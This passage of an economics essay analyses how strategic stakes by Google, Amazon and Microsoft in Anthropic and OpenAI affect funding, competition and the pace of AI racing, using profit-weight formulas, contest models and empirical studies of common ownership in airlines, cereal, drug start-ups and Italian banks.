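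The proposal would have made Google sell its shares in Anthropic and banned it from investing more. The sale would have taken no cash out of Anthropic, because the buyer pays the previous owner. Anthropic had already been through one such sale in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell a stake of nearly 8%, mostly to financial investors, for about $1.3 billion in total. The ban on new investments would have mattered far more. Google had put around $3 billion into Anthropic by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*, and about $33 billion by November 2026. Roughly nine-tenths of Google's investment therefore came after the government had proposed the ban.

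### Who paid for OpenAI and Anthropic

The table divides the two companies' main funding between strategic and other investors, using Barnett's data, the FTC's study and the companies' announcements. Barnett cautions that published amounts may be maximum commitments rather than cash.

| Developer and date | Strategic investors | Other investors | Form of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–23 | $13 billion from Microsoft | Very little | $11.6 billion paid by September 2025, part of it reportedly in cloud credit |
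| OpenAI, October 2024 | A minority of $6.6 billion | Most of it, led by Thrive Capital | Mainly cash |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A small part of $40 billion | Most of it, led by SoftBank | Paid in stages, partly conditional on restructuring |
| OpenAI, 2026 | At least $80 billion | At most $42 billion | $35 billion from Amazon is conditional |
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | None | $704 million, mostly from FTX | Cash |
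| Anthropic, 2023–24 | $10.55 billion from Google and Amazon | About $1.2 billion | In stages, with at least $7 billion in cloud commitments |
| Anthropic, March and September 2025 | Very little | Nearly all of $16.5 billion | Cash |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Some of $30 billion | The rest, led by GIC and Coatue | Mainly cash |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $40 billion from Google | None | $10 billion at once, the rest possibly tied to revenue |
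| Anthropic, November 2026 | $26 billion from suppliers | The public share offering | Cash |

Barnett's account fits the early years well. Microsoft supplied almost all of OpenAI's money until 2024, and Google and Amazon supplied about nine-tenths of what Anthropic raised in 2023 and 2024. After that, financial investors were willing to lead very large funding rounds. Google and Amazon have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, but about $40 billion of that came after 2024, when Anthropic could have raised money from other investors.

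OpenAI's 2026 round is harder to interpret. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion, Amazon and Nvidia supplied $45 billion of the remaining $87 billion, or about half. SoftBank, which also took part, began as a financial backer but is now a supplier too, because it leases a data-centre campus to OpenAI. It doesn't sell a rival frontier model, so competition authorities have less reason to worry about its stake than about Microsoft's.

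### Could anyone else have paid?

A cloud company can afford to invest when a financial investor cannot, because it also profits from what the developer spends on computing. Suppose an investor pays I for shares that it expects to be worth V, and its cloud business earns an extra profit c from the developer. A financial investor needs V to be at least I. A cloud company needs only V + c to be at least I. Its money is therefore essential when

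I − c ≤ V < I

Google first invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $3 billion on Google's cloud. If Google earned 30% on that spending, its profit (c) was $900 million, and the investment made sense as long as the shares were worth at least $1.65 billion. A pension fund, with no cloud profit, would have needed them to be worth at least $2.55 billion.

Cloud credit works in a similar way. A company that pays for shares with $1 billion of credit may spend only $600 million to provide the computing. But this advantage depends on spare capacity. If other customers are waiting for the same machines, the credit costs the company $1 billion in lost sales, and c falls to zero. A shortage of computing therefore reduces strategic investors' advantage as a source of money, even though developers want access to those investors' computers more.

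The formula also holds the price fixed, but a developer can usually lower it. Many developers that could not have raised money on Google's terms could have raised it by selling a larger stake. Their founders would have had less money and control, but the developers would still exist.

For OpenAI in 2019, I find Barnett's claim plausible.

OpenAI had no significant product and had capped its investors' returns. SoftBank's Vision Fund was putting billions into loss-making companies at the time, but mostly into those with customers. Microsoft's emails show that it feared losing OpenAI to Amazon, so the most likely alternative to Microsoft was another cloud company, which a strict rule would also have blocked.

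By 2024, financial investors had become willing to back an unproven developer if they trusted its founders. xAI raised $6 billion that May, about a year after its launch, and Safe Superintelligence, a new developer with no product, raised $1 billion from venture capitalists that September.

Anthropic's share sale further weakens the argument for mature developers. The banks bought extra shares for about $12.2 billion, more than Google and Amazon had agreed to invest in total by the end of 2024. To replace the $26 billion from its suppliers, Anthropic would have had to sell the public about 313 million more shares, or 2.37% of the company. It might have had to accept a slightly lower price, but it would almost certainly have stayed at the frontier.

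A new developer cannot do this, and developing frontier models has become much more expensive. Safe Superintelligence's first $1 billion would cover about ten days of Anthropic's computing bill from SpaceX. Barnett's argument may therefore be stronger for a company starting today than for Anthropic in 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a partial exception. It grew out of a hedge fund, and Barnett cites estimates that its development and infrastructure cost about $500 million, which venture capitalists could have paid.

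Enforcers could account for this difference by allowing strategic stakes in young developers and challenging those stakes later, which Section 7 of the Clayton Act already permits. Investors who expected a forced sale would pay somewhat less at the start, but Google and Amazon would still make very large profits if they had to sell their stakes in Anthropic at its current price.

### Shared investors and start-up survival

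Evidence from other start-ups suggests that sharing an investor with a competitor can help a young company survive. In *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, Eldar and Grennan (2023) studied about 15,000 American start-ups between 1995 and 2018. Venture capitalists often sit on the boards of the companies they back, and they risk a lawsuit if they pass a business opportunity from one company to another. Between 2000 and 2016, eight states let companies waive this liability, which made it safer to invest in several start-ups in the same industry.

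The waivers depend on where a company is legally incorporated, not where it operates. Eldar and Grennan could therefore compare similar start-ups in the same place and industry that fell under different laws. After a state changed its law, its start-ups became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another company in their industry. The economists then used the legal changes to estimate what sharing an investor did to a start-up's prospects:

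| Outcome | Estimated effect of a shared investor |
|---|---|
| Funding rounds | 1.14 more, against a median of two |
| Chance of going public | 3.7 points higher, against an average of about 6% |
| Chance of a sale to another company | 2.1 points higher, with weaker statistical support |
| Chance of failure | 12.5 points lower |

These effects are large, but they rest on the assumption that the new laws affected start-ups only by encouraging shared investment. Eldar and Grennan acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, and shared investment may already have been rising in these states before the laws changed. Their results still held in many checks, including one that left out companies first incorporated in Delaware, where most start-ups incorporate.

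Anthropic's situation is very different from that of these start-ups. A venture capitalist who owns parts of two competitors wants both to do well and has no product of its own to protect, whereas Google sells Gemini. The benefits also came through directors. Start-ups without a venture capitalist on the board gained little or nothing from a shared investor, and those whose directors sat on other start-ups' boards gained most. Google and Amazon have no directors at Anthropic, so the study gives little reason to expect their stakes to help it in this way. The study is more relevant to interlocks, because stricter enforcement of section 8 could remove some of the directors who seem to help young companies survive.

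A start-up that survives also may not stay independent. Start-ups with a shared investor were slightly more likely to become part of another company in the same investor's portfolio, though this result disappeared in one of four versions of the test. A sale like that counts as a success for investors but leaves one fewer competitor.

### Developers that never start

An investment that keeps one developer in business may deter investors from funding another. Suppose a new developer needs $5 billion and has a 20% chance of building a business worth $40 billion. Its expected value is $8 billion, so investors will fund it. Then a cloud company puts $10 billion into an established rival, and the newcomer's chance of success falls to 10%. Its expected value is now $4 billion, so investors won't fund it. Baasch's count includes the developer that the cloud company sustained but not the one that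 its investment prevented.

This can happen even if the cloud company treats every customer fairly. Foreclosure would make it worse, as would any understanding that investors should back only one developer. But a large strategic investment can also persuade financial investors that a field is worth entering. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 may well have had that effect, since xAI, Mistral and several other developers started within months.

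Investors' records could show which effect is larger. The most useful would be records of the offers OpenAI and Anthropic received from financial investors before they accepted money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If they received none, or only offers far too small to pay for training a competitive model, Barnett is probably right about those years. The FTC could demand such records under the power it used for its earlier study, but it would also need to hear from developers that tried to raise money and failed. Researchers could then check whether developers without a strategic backer found it harder to raise money just after each large deal, compared with start-ups in parts of the AI industry that the deal did not threaten.

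### What this would mean for racing

If Barnett is right, looser rules sustain more frontier developers, and stricter rules would concentrate the work in companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. This does not settle whether a smaller field would race less. Strategic investment also affects speed directly. Barnett counts it as a benefit that Microsoft's investment probably accelerated OpenAI's launch and may have helped OpenAI overtake Google. On his account, the investment added a developer and put Google under pressure to move faster.

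The effect on safety also depends on which developers a strict rule would remove. Developers without a profitable parent company are most at risk. In 2023, Anthropic, founded with a stated focus on safety, was far more exposed than Google or Meta. Losing a developer that tests more carefully than its rivals could reduce both the number of companies racing and the safety work at each one that remains, particularly if the others had been copying its practices.

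## The case that shared ownership slows the race

A company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins. When Anthropic beats Google to a customer, Google gets back 13.4% of the profit as a shareholder, so it has slightly less reason to rush. If strategic investors think this way, their stakes slow the race a little, and an authority that ordered them to sell would speed it up.

Competition authorities accept that this mechanism exists and consider it harmful. It is the profit channel in Guideline 11, which Vives and Vravosinos (2024) cite as a sign that authorities take overlapping ownership seriously. The disagreement is about whether weaker rivalry is still harmful when the companies are racing to build something dangerous.

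### Fewer rivals, or shared control

The closest published arguments about AI concern mergers and joint control, not minority stakes. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that AI would be easiest to slow down if the industry were horizontally but not vertically integrated. An industry is horizontally integrated when companies doing the same work merge or cooperate, and vertically integrated when one company does several stages of the work, such as making chips and training models.

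The argument starts from the idea that a single cautious developer with a clear lead could take its time, while several close rivals might each cut corners to get ahead. AI Impacts doubts that AI development is a race, but points out that developers may speed up just because they believe it is one.

The second half is about who could stop an incautious developer. AI Impacts imagines five companies, each the only one at its stage of production: chips, operating systems, training data, basic models, and further training to adapt those models to particular uses. If any of the five became alarmed, it could make progress harder for the rest, who would have no competing supplier to turn to. Antitrust law typically takes the opposite approach, accepting vertical integration and treating horizontal integration as a problem. AI Impacts thinks this is right for technologies whose progress is clearly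 good, but not for one that might threaten human survival.

Google's stake in Anthropic creates both kinds of link, because Google competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips and computing. By this reasoning, the link between competitors is welcome but the link with a supplier is not. But AI Impacts considers what a supplier could do and says little about its incentives. A company that made all the world's AI chips could slow AI down, but it would lose a great deal of money by doing so.

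Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose sharing control instead. They think developers race partly because whoever comes first will decide how to use the technology. If several companies and governments could jointly direct one system, each would have less need to be first. Designing the system to take in the beliefs and values of several users might make this easier.

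Critch and Krueger also expect shared control to restrain risk-taking. One group might accept some danger to the public to pursue its own goals, but a second group controlling the same system would object, because it would face the danger without sharing those goals. They suggest that each member of a governing committee could have the authority to start a shutdown. They warn that shared control can blur responsibility and encourage groupthink, and that companies may find it hard to share control while respecting "the letter and spirit of antitrust laws".

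Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting, so if Anthropic built the most powerful AI first, Google would receive money but have no say in how Anthropic used it. The stake can ease a race for profit, but it does little to reassure a company that races because it doesn't trust its rivals with the technology. Voting shares and board seats would come closer to what Critch and Krueger have in mind, but they would also make a UK or EU merger review more likely.

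### Calculating the profit weight

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) provides the standard way to calculate how much weight a company gives to a rival's profit. It separates the right to part of the profits from the power to influence decisions, though a share usually carries both.

Suppose an investor controls company 1, owns half of it and owns 10% of its competitor, company 2. An extra dollar of profit brings the investor 50 cents if company 1 earns it and 10 cents if company 2 does. The investor therefore wants company 1 to value a dollar of company 2's profit as much as 20 cents of its own. The profit weight, λ, is 0.2, twice the investor's 10% stake in company 2.

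Most companies have many shareholders with different degrees of control. Salop and O'Brien assume that managers try to please each shareholder in proportion to that shareholder's control. Let β<sub>i1</sub> and β<sub>i2</sub> be shareholder i's shares of the profits of companies 1 and 2, and let γ<sub>i1</sub> be the shareholder's share of control over company 1. The managers of company 1 then maximise the sum, over all its shareholders, of

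γ<sub>i1</sub> × (β<sub>i1</sub>π<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>i2</sub>π<sub>2</sub>)

Dividing this by everything that multiplies π<sub>1</sub> gives π<sub>1</sub> + λπ<sub>2</sub>, where

λ = Σ γ<sub>i1</sub>β<sub>i2</sub> / Σ γ<sub>i1</sub>β<sub>i1</sub>

*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) traces the idea behind the formula to the economist Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of a coefficient of "effective sympathy" between companies.

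The formula gives a λ of 0.134 for Google, whoever controls the company. Someone who owns 1% of Google receives 1% of Google's own profit and, through Google's stake, 0.134% of Anthropic's, and this ratio is the same for every Google shareholder. λ would be slightly higher if Google's shareholders also owned Anthropic shares directly, as some index funds may.

In the other direction, Google has a share of Anthropic's profits but no votes, so its γ is zero. The founders and the trust control Anthropic, so unless they own a lot of Google stock, Anthropic's weight on Google's profit is zero. Under the formula, OpenAI and Anthropic also have no reason to compete less aggressively with each other, because although Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both, they do not appoint either company's board.

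Control would make a large difference. If Google had complete control of Anthropic but still owned only 13.4%, Anthropic would weight each dollar of Google's profit about 7.5 times (1/0.134) as heavily as a dollar of its own. Google would want Anthropic to give up $7 of profit to earn Google an extra $1, because Google would bear only 94 cents of the loss. Anthropic's directors have legal duties to its other shareholders that would probably rule out anything so blatant.

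If Google had partial control of Anthropic, the weight Anthropic would place on Google's profit would depend heavily on assumptions. If Google's control matched its 13.4% of the shares, the weight would be 0.17 with one investor owning all the other shares, but about 5 with the other investors owning 1% each, because none of them could then offset Google's influence. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), O'Brien, who had helped devise the framework almost two decades earlier, still described how ownership translates into control as unsettled. The estimate for Google avoids most of this difficulty because Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

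Investors can also gain influence without votes. Hunold and Schluetter explain that influence over a company has the same effect as giving that company a financial interest in its investor. Britain's CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, so OpenAI probably gave some weight to Microsoft's profit at the time. Anthropic may likewise hesitate to upset a company that rents it so many computers, but nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

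### A race between two developers

The following example uses an invented prize and the real size of Google's stake. Google and Anthropic compete for a prize Π, the profit from leading the market. Each spends on speed, for instance on extra chips and engineers, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending. If Google spends x<sub>G</sub> and Anthropic spends x<sub>A</sub>, total spending is X = x<sub>G</sub> + x<sub>A</sub>, and Google wins with probability x<sub>G</sub>/X.

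Without a stake, each company keeps spending until another dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. For Google and Anthropic respectively, this means

Π × x<sub>A</sub>/X² = 1 and Π × x<sub>G</sub>/X² = 1

Both conditions hold when each spends Π/4, so total spending is Π/2. If the prize is $100 billion, each spends $25 billion. This is racing in the strict sense, since both could halve their spending without changing their chances of winning, but neither will cut alone because the other would then be more likely to win.

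Now Google buys its stake. If Anthropic wins, Google receives λΠ as a shareholder, so winning is worth only (1 − λ)Π more to Google than losing. Its condition becomes

(1 − λ) × Π × x<sub>A</sub>/X² = 1

Anthropic's condition stays the same. Solving the two together gives

X = Π(1 − λ)/(2 − λ)

With λ at 0.134 and a prize of $100 billion, total spending falls 7.2%, from $50 billion to $46.4 billion. Google spends $21.5 billion, 14% less than before, while Anthropic spends $24.9 billion, almost the same as before. Anthropic hardly reacts because, in a nearly even contest, a slightly slower rival barely changes the value of spending another dollar on speed.

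The table shows the same calculation for the three largest corporate stakes, treating each investor and its developer as the only two competitors. It uses 25% for Microsoft, the middle of the likely range, and counts all of Amazon's notes.

| Investor and developer | Profit weight | Investor's spending | Developer's spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic | 0.134 | −14% | −0.5% | −7% |
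| Amazon, Anthropic | 0.236 | −25% | −2% | −13% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | 0.25 | −27% | −2% | −14% |

Google's row matters most for racing because Google is the only one of the three investors whose models rank with the best. A 7% reduction is also small in an industry that grows this fast. If spending on speed doubled every year, the two developers' combined spending would reach any given level less than six weeks later than without the stake.

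Nearly all of the slowdown comes from Google. If the danger depends on how fast the leading developer goes, the stake barely reduces it, because Anthropic is now slightly ahead and has barely slowed. Anthropic's chance of winning rises from 50% to 54%, which is good for safety if Anthropic is the more careful developer and bad if Google is.

The example also assumes that the people who set Gemini's budget think about the Anthropic shares. Google's senior managers can hardly overlook shares worth about $147 billion at the offering price. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet had already recorded an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake. But if the executives who decide when to release a Gemini model earn their bonuses by beating Claude, the true weight could be well below 0.134.

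Google almost certainly did not buy the stake to slow the race. In the example, its profit from its own models falls from $25 billion to $24.9 billion, while Anthropic's profit rises from $25 billion to $28.7 billion. Google gets only 13.4% of that rise, and if it had paid a price for the stake that reflected the higher profit, it would have gained nothing from the rise. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) describes the same pattern in earlier research on ordinary markets, where most of the benefit of such a stake tends to go to other companies. Any slowing is then a side effect of an investment Google made for other reasons, such as the return on its shares and the cloud contract.

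### If the fastest developer always wins

In the example, a developer that spends less than its rival still has a good chance of winning. Konrad studies a harsher contest in which the highest spender always wins and nobody gets their money back. Each company has to keep its spending unpredictable, because a rival that knew the amount could spend slightly more and take the whole prize.

Konrad's formulas give a larger effect. Without a stake, two equal developers competing for $100 billion spend $50 billion each on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. With a 13.4% stake, Google does not compete about one time in seven, and its average spending falls by 25%. Winning is now worth only $86.6 billion to Google, so it never spends more than that, and Anthropic never has to either. Anthropic's average spending therefore falls by 13%. Total spending falls by 19%, compared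 with 7% in the first example.

A large enough stake can lead the strongest company to stay out of the race, though Konrad shows that a third company may then take its place.

The AI market of 2026 looks more like the first contest, since several developers have many customers at once. But some people in the industry expect the first company to build much more capable AI to gain a lasting advantage. A company that believes this faces a contest closer to Konrad's, where shared profits would slow it more. It might also care more about who controls the technology than about the profits, in which case a non-voting stake would hardly affect it.

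### When the investment makes speed cheaper

Google paid about $33 billion for its shares and notes in Anthropic, and Anthropic could use that money to develop AI faster. The argument so far has left this money out.

Suppose the investment lets Anthropic buy speed more cheaply, so that it pays k for speed that costs Google one dollar. Anthropic now keeps buying until another unit adds k to its expected winnings, so its condition becomes Π × x<sub>G</sub>/X² = k. Google has already paid for its shares, so its own condition does not change. If x<sub>A</sub> and X now measure speed at Google's prices instead of money, the total is

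X = Π(1 − λ)/(1 + k(1 − λ))

This returns to Π/2, the level without any stake, when Anthropic's unit cost has fallen by λ/(1 − λ), which is 15.5% for Google's stake. If the cost falls further, the two developers together buy more speed than if Google had never invested. The threshold is higher for Amazon (31%) and Microsoft (33%) because their larger profit weights hold them back more.

At Google's threshold, Google buys $21.1 billion worth of speed, and Anthropic buys $28.9 billion worth for only $24.4 billion. Their combined speed is the same as it would have been without the stake, but they still spend 9% less in total. Someone who looked only at their budgets would wrongly conclude that the race had slowed.

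A saving of 15.5% is large but possible for a young company. Suppose Anthropic needs $10 billion worth of chips, and other investors would want a return of $3 billion for financing them, while Google would accept $1 billion. Google's financing would cut the full cost from $13 billion to $11 billion, or by 15.4%, which would almost exactly cancel the effect of the stake. In 2023 Google's money may well have saved Anthropic more than that. Now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, a further investment by Google probably saves it much less.

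If Google's money was all that kept Anthropic in business, then without the stake Google would have had no competitor and no reason to race. In that case, the stake creates a race that would not otherwise exist, and reduces its intensity only slightly.

The money speeds a developer up when it arrives, but the investor has a reason to hold back for as long as it keeps its shares, because it gains from the developer's profits. A stake may therefore add to racing in its first years and reduce it later. If regulators allow strategic stakes in young developers and challenge them later, a forced sale would remove the investor's reason to hold back while the developer kept the money. Of all the possible policies, this one might well lead to the most racing.

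### Sellers of chips and computing

Strategic investors also earn money when developers buy their products. For Nvidia, these sales matter far more than its stakes in developers, so it would lose money if all its customers slowed down.

Google's position is more complicated because it also competes with Anthropic. In the two-developer example, each extra dollar that Anthropic spends on speed lowers Google's expected winnings by about a dollar. If Google earned 30 cents on that dollar by supplying the computing, it would still lose about 70 cents, so it would prefer Anthropic to spend less. But refusing to supply the computing might not prevent the spending. Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and one of them would probably take any order that Google turned down. Google would then lose the sale and face the same faster rival. Competition between suppliers thus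 gives each of them a reason to help a developer go faster, even if all of them would be better off if it slowed down.

Anthropic's contract with Google weakens this incentive, because Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. Google therefore gains from a faster Anthropic only if Anthropic buys more than the minimum. The revenue targets that Rijo found in the contracts have the opposite effect, because they reward Anthropic for growing fast.

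Income from reselling Claude can also make Google compete less hard. When a customer buys Claude through Google's cloud, Google keeps a fee, and Lichtenberg cites a report that Anthropic's fees to its cloud partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude but stays on Google's cloud, Google recovers part of the lost profit through this fee, on top of what it gets from its 13.4% stake. Google therefore has more reason to value Anthropic's success with these customers than its shareholding suggests, and it would still have some reason if it sold every share. A competition authority that wanted Google to compete at full strength would have to look at the resale contract as well as the stake.

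### Research that rivals can copy

López and Vives give a different reason why shared ownership might not slow developers down. In their model, companies choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their costs. Research findings can spill over to rivals, on a scale from zero, where rivals learn nothing, to one, where a company's research cuts its rivals' costs as much as its own.

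Shared ownership has two opposing effects on research. Companies that care about each other's profits produce less to keep prices high, and a company that produces less gains less from lower costs, so it does less research. But each company also takes into account the benefit its research brings to its rivals, which it previously ignored. This leads it to do more research, and the effect grows with the size of the spillover.

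If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the second effect is stronger when the spillover is greater than 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of companies. The threshold is one-third for two companies and one-sixth for five. At a somewhat higher spillover, the companies may also produce more, because the savings from extra research outweigh their wish to keep prices high. López and Vives expect such gains mainly in markets that are not too concentrated. They cite estimates that the average spillover across American industries is between 0.4 and 0.5, which is above the threshold for two companies, though spillovers vary widely by industry.

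Nobody has a reliable figure for how much frontier AI developers' research spills over to their rivals. Ideas travel quickly when researchers publish papers or change employers, and rivals can study a new AI model as soon as it is on sale. Developers also keep many of their methods secret, which reduces spillovers. The economic model also differs from the case of Google and Anthropic. Every company in it owns an equal share of every other, whereas Anthropic owns none of Google and gains no new reason to do research that helps Google. The economic model also has no prize for coming first. Google could therefore spend less on beating Anthropic to a launch and more on research that both can use.

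The effect on safety depends on which research spreads most easily. Suppose a new way to detect deception in AI models would cost Google $100 million to develop and would save Google and Anthropic $90 million each. Without a stake in Anthropic, Google would lose $10 million, so it would not start the project. With a 13.4% stake, it would also gain about $12 million from Anthropic's saving, so the project would just be worth doing. Developers can share safety methods without losing much of their advantage over each other, so safety research may have unusually large spillovers. But the same arithmetic applies to a cheaper way of training models. If Google developed one because it would also profit from Anthropic's use of it, both companies could build more powerful models sooner.

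## Evidence from other industries on whether part-owners soften competition

A profit weight of 0.134 describes how Google would behave if its managers took its Anthropic shares fully into account. Nobody has published a test of whether they do. Economists have looked for similar behaviour in other industries, mostly among companies partly owned by the same investment funds, but still disagree about the results.

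### Airline tickets and breakfast cereal

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) used ticket and shareholding data from 2001 to 2014 to examine whether US air fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had the same large shareholders. In *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) describes their work as potentially the first empirical evidence that this very common pattern of ownership reduces competition.

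Azar and colleagues start from the usual index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Four airlines with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500 points. For each airline and each of its rivals, they then add the product of the two market shares and the weight the airline gives that rival's profits. If every weight were 0.3, this would add 12 × 25 × 25 × 0.3, or 2,250 points. At the time, American authorities presumed that a merger in a concentrated market would probably increase market power if it added more than 200 points. Azar and colleagues found that shared shareholders alone added about ten times that many points.

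When common ownership of the airlines on a route increased, fares tended to rise too. To test whether common ownership was the cause, Azar and colleagues used the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. The purchase combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons unrelated to fares. It increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on those routes. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

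The main weakness of the measure is that it includes market shares, which can change for many reasons. Suppose two airlines split a route evenly and each gives the other's profits a weight of 0.3. Shared ownership adds 1,500 points. If one airline cuts fares and wins 80% of the passengers, the addition falls to 960, although no investor has bought or sold a share. A researcher could then mistakenly attribute the lower fares to a drop in shared ownership.

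Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, found that the correlation between the measure of common ownership and fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. They tested this with a placebo, a version of the measure meant to keep market shares fixed. The results also depended on how they measured investors' control.

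Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo does not keep market shares fixed. Airlines enter and leave routes, so the data do not cover the same airlines in every period, which ties the placebo to the market shares it was supposed to remove. They proposed another way to separate the two and stood by their original result.

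The dispute is unresolved. The problem with market shares affects the evidence from BlackRock's purchase less, but that evidence comes from a single deal made just after a financial crisis. It is also unclear how a fund that owns a few percent of each airline would get managers to charge more for a particular flight.

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) avoids the disputed measure. Cereal suits this question because the four largest companies have roughly 85% of the American market, according to the public radio station KAZU (2021). The paper uses supermarket scanner data to compare two descriptions of how these companies set prices, one in which each company maximises only its own profit and one in which it also gives weight to its rivals' profits because they share shareholders.

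Each description implies a markup, and therefore a cost of making the cereal. For a box that sells for $4.00, the markup might be $1.40 and the cost $2.60 if the company cares only about itself, or $1.80 and $2.20 if it also cares about rivals. Suppose the companies' shareholders come to overlap more while the price stays at $4.00. The second description then implies a larger markup, and so a lower cost. But a change in share ownership should not make cereal cheaper to produce, so an implied cost that moves with shareholdings is a sign that the description is wrong.

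Backus and colleagues found that the data fit the first description better. By their calculation, common ownership would have had a large effect on prices if companies had acted on it, so the test had a good chance of detecting a difference. But the test covers only one industry, and not an ideal one. Quaker, one of the four companies, belongs to PepsiCo, which earns most of its money from drinks and snacks, so PepsiCo's shareholders have little reason to tell its managers how to price cereal. The test also only chooses the better of two descriptions, so it doesn't rule out an effect much weaker than the full profit weights imply.

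I read the two studies together as weak evidence that investment funds soften price competition. They are less informative about a company like Google, which owns shares in its rival directly.

### Drug start-ups and research spending

AI developers compete mostly by building better models, so studies of how part-owners affect research are more relevant here than studies of how they affect prices. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) examines what venture capital firms do when they own parts of two start-ups that are developing similar drugs. An earlier version of the paper reports that 39% of the start-ups in its data shared a venture capital firm with a close competitor.

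Researchers looked at cases where one start-up made progress on a drug, leaving a competitor with a closely related drug behind. Lagging start-ups that shared an investor with the leader were less likely than other lagging start-ups to take their own drug to the next stage, and less likely to raise more venture capital. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the investors could still profit from the laggard by moving it to projects that did not overlap with the leader's.

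Investors had two possible reasons to do this. They may have wanted to avoid paying twice for the same research, which fits the finding that the effect was stronger where research cost more. They may also have wanted the surviving drug to face less competition, which would explain why the effect was stronger where the technologies were more similar and there were few other competitors. Li and colleagues find signs of both, but conclude that the shared investors appear to benefit society overall by making research more efficient.

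A shared investor can also see both start-ups' results before outsiders do, and may stop funding the laggard because its drug is worse. In that case the start-up would have struggled anyway once others saw the results, and common ownership only brought the decision forward. Li and colleagues' comparison cannot fully separate funding cuts made for this reason from those made to limit competition.

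These findings seem to conflict with those of Eldar and Grennan, who found that start-ups with a shared investor failed less often. But Eldar and Grennan measured the average effect of sharing an investor with any company in the same industry, while Li and colleagues looked at close competitors just after one had pulled ahead. An investor might help most of its start-ups and still give up on the few that have fallen behind another of its holdings.

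Leccese later found that the order of investment matters in venture capital. Start-ups whose investor had already backed a competitor raised more than start-ups without a shared investor. The start-up backed first benefited if both investments came in the same year, but otherwise tended to lose out. Microsoft invested in OpenAI years before it invested in Anthropic, and Amazon did the reverse, so the first large backers of OpenAI and Anthropic have each invested in the other lab. But neither lab depends on one investor as a young start-up does, and both have raised far more money since.

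The shared investors in Li and colleagues' drug study behaved much like the executives at one cloud company who saw little sense in spending twice on generative AI, according to documents the FTC obtained. The cloud company still went on to build its own models. The investors in the drug study could hold back a start-up by refusing it money, and the start-up had few other sources of funding. A cloud company that holds back its own models gives up a product, and perhaps also the knowledge it would need if the partnership ended.

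The best evidence on large companies is a study of common ownership and innovation across American industries, by Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*. It tests López and Vives's theory that shared owners want a company to do more research if its rivals can learn from that research, but less if the research mainly takes customers from those rivals.

Antón and colleagues measured how similar companies were in their technologies and in their products. Makers of aircraft engines and power-station turbines, for example, use similar technology but have different customers, while two soft-drink companies have the same customers but may have little technology to learn from each other. Common ownership was associated with more innovation where companies had similar technologies and less where they had similar products, so its overall effect differed widely from company to company.

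This is a correlation, and companies with shared owners may differ in other ways. Like the airline study, this one included a test that used only ownership changes from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors. The 2024 working paper reports that the results persisted in this test, but the published version claims this for only "some" of them. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence that shared ownership causes it is weaker than the working paper suggested.

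Google and Anthropic train similar models with similar methods and sell them to many of the same customers, so the two effects work in opposite directions, and the study gives no basis for predicting which would be stronger. It does suggest that shared ownership should encourage research on safety methods, which take few customers from a rival, more than research on faster ways to build the next model.

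### Shared directors at Italian banks

The clearest evidence that a link between competitors raised prices comes from shared directors rather than shareholdings. In 2011 Italy banned interlocks between competing banks, insurers and other financial companies. The banks had not expected the ban, and *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) used it to test whether shared directors had kept interest rates high.

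The study used the fact that many Italian companies borrow from several banks at once. Suppose a furniture maker borrows from bank A, which had shared a director with a competing bank, and from bank B, which had not. If the furniture maker becomes riskier, both banks should charge it more. If only A lowers its rate after the ban on shared directors, the cause is probably a change at A rather than a change in the borrower.

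Banks that had shared directors cut their loan rates by 0.14 percentage points relative to other banks, which saves a company €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The fall was larger for financially strong borrowers and where the linked banks together had a large share of the market. Rates at these banks also became more varied, as one would expect if the banks had previously taken each other's rates into account when setting their own.

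The method accounts well for changes in borrowers but less well for changes in banks. The ban came during the euro debt crisis, which hit some banks harder than others, and the banks with shared directors may have recovered differently. The ban may also have been only partly effective. Ghezzi and Picciau (2022), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Italian interlocking ban*, describe conflicting evidence, including studies that found interlocks became less common after the ban but did not disappear. If some banks kept their links, the full effect of shared directors would be larger than 14 basis points.

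The result supports the premise of section 8 of the Clayton Act. It matters for AI mainly because it shows that competitors can soften competition through shared directors, even if neither company owns shares in the other. An order to sell a stake would not end such a link unless the director also left.

### Delivery Hero and Glovo

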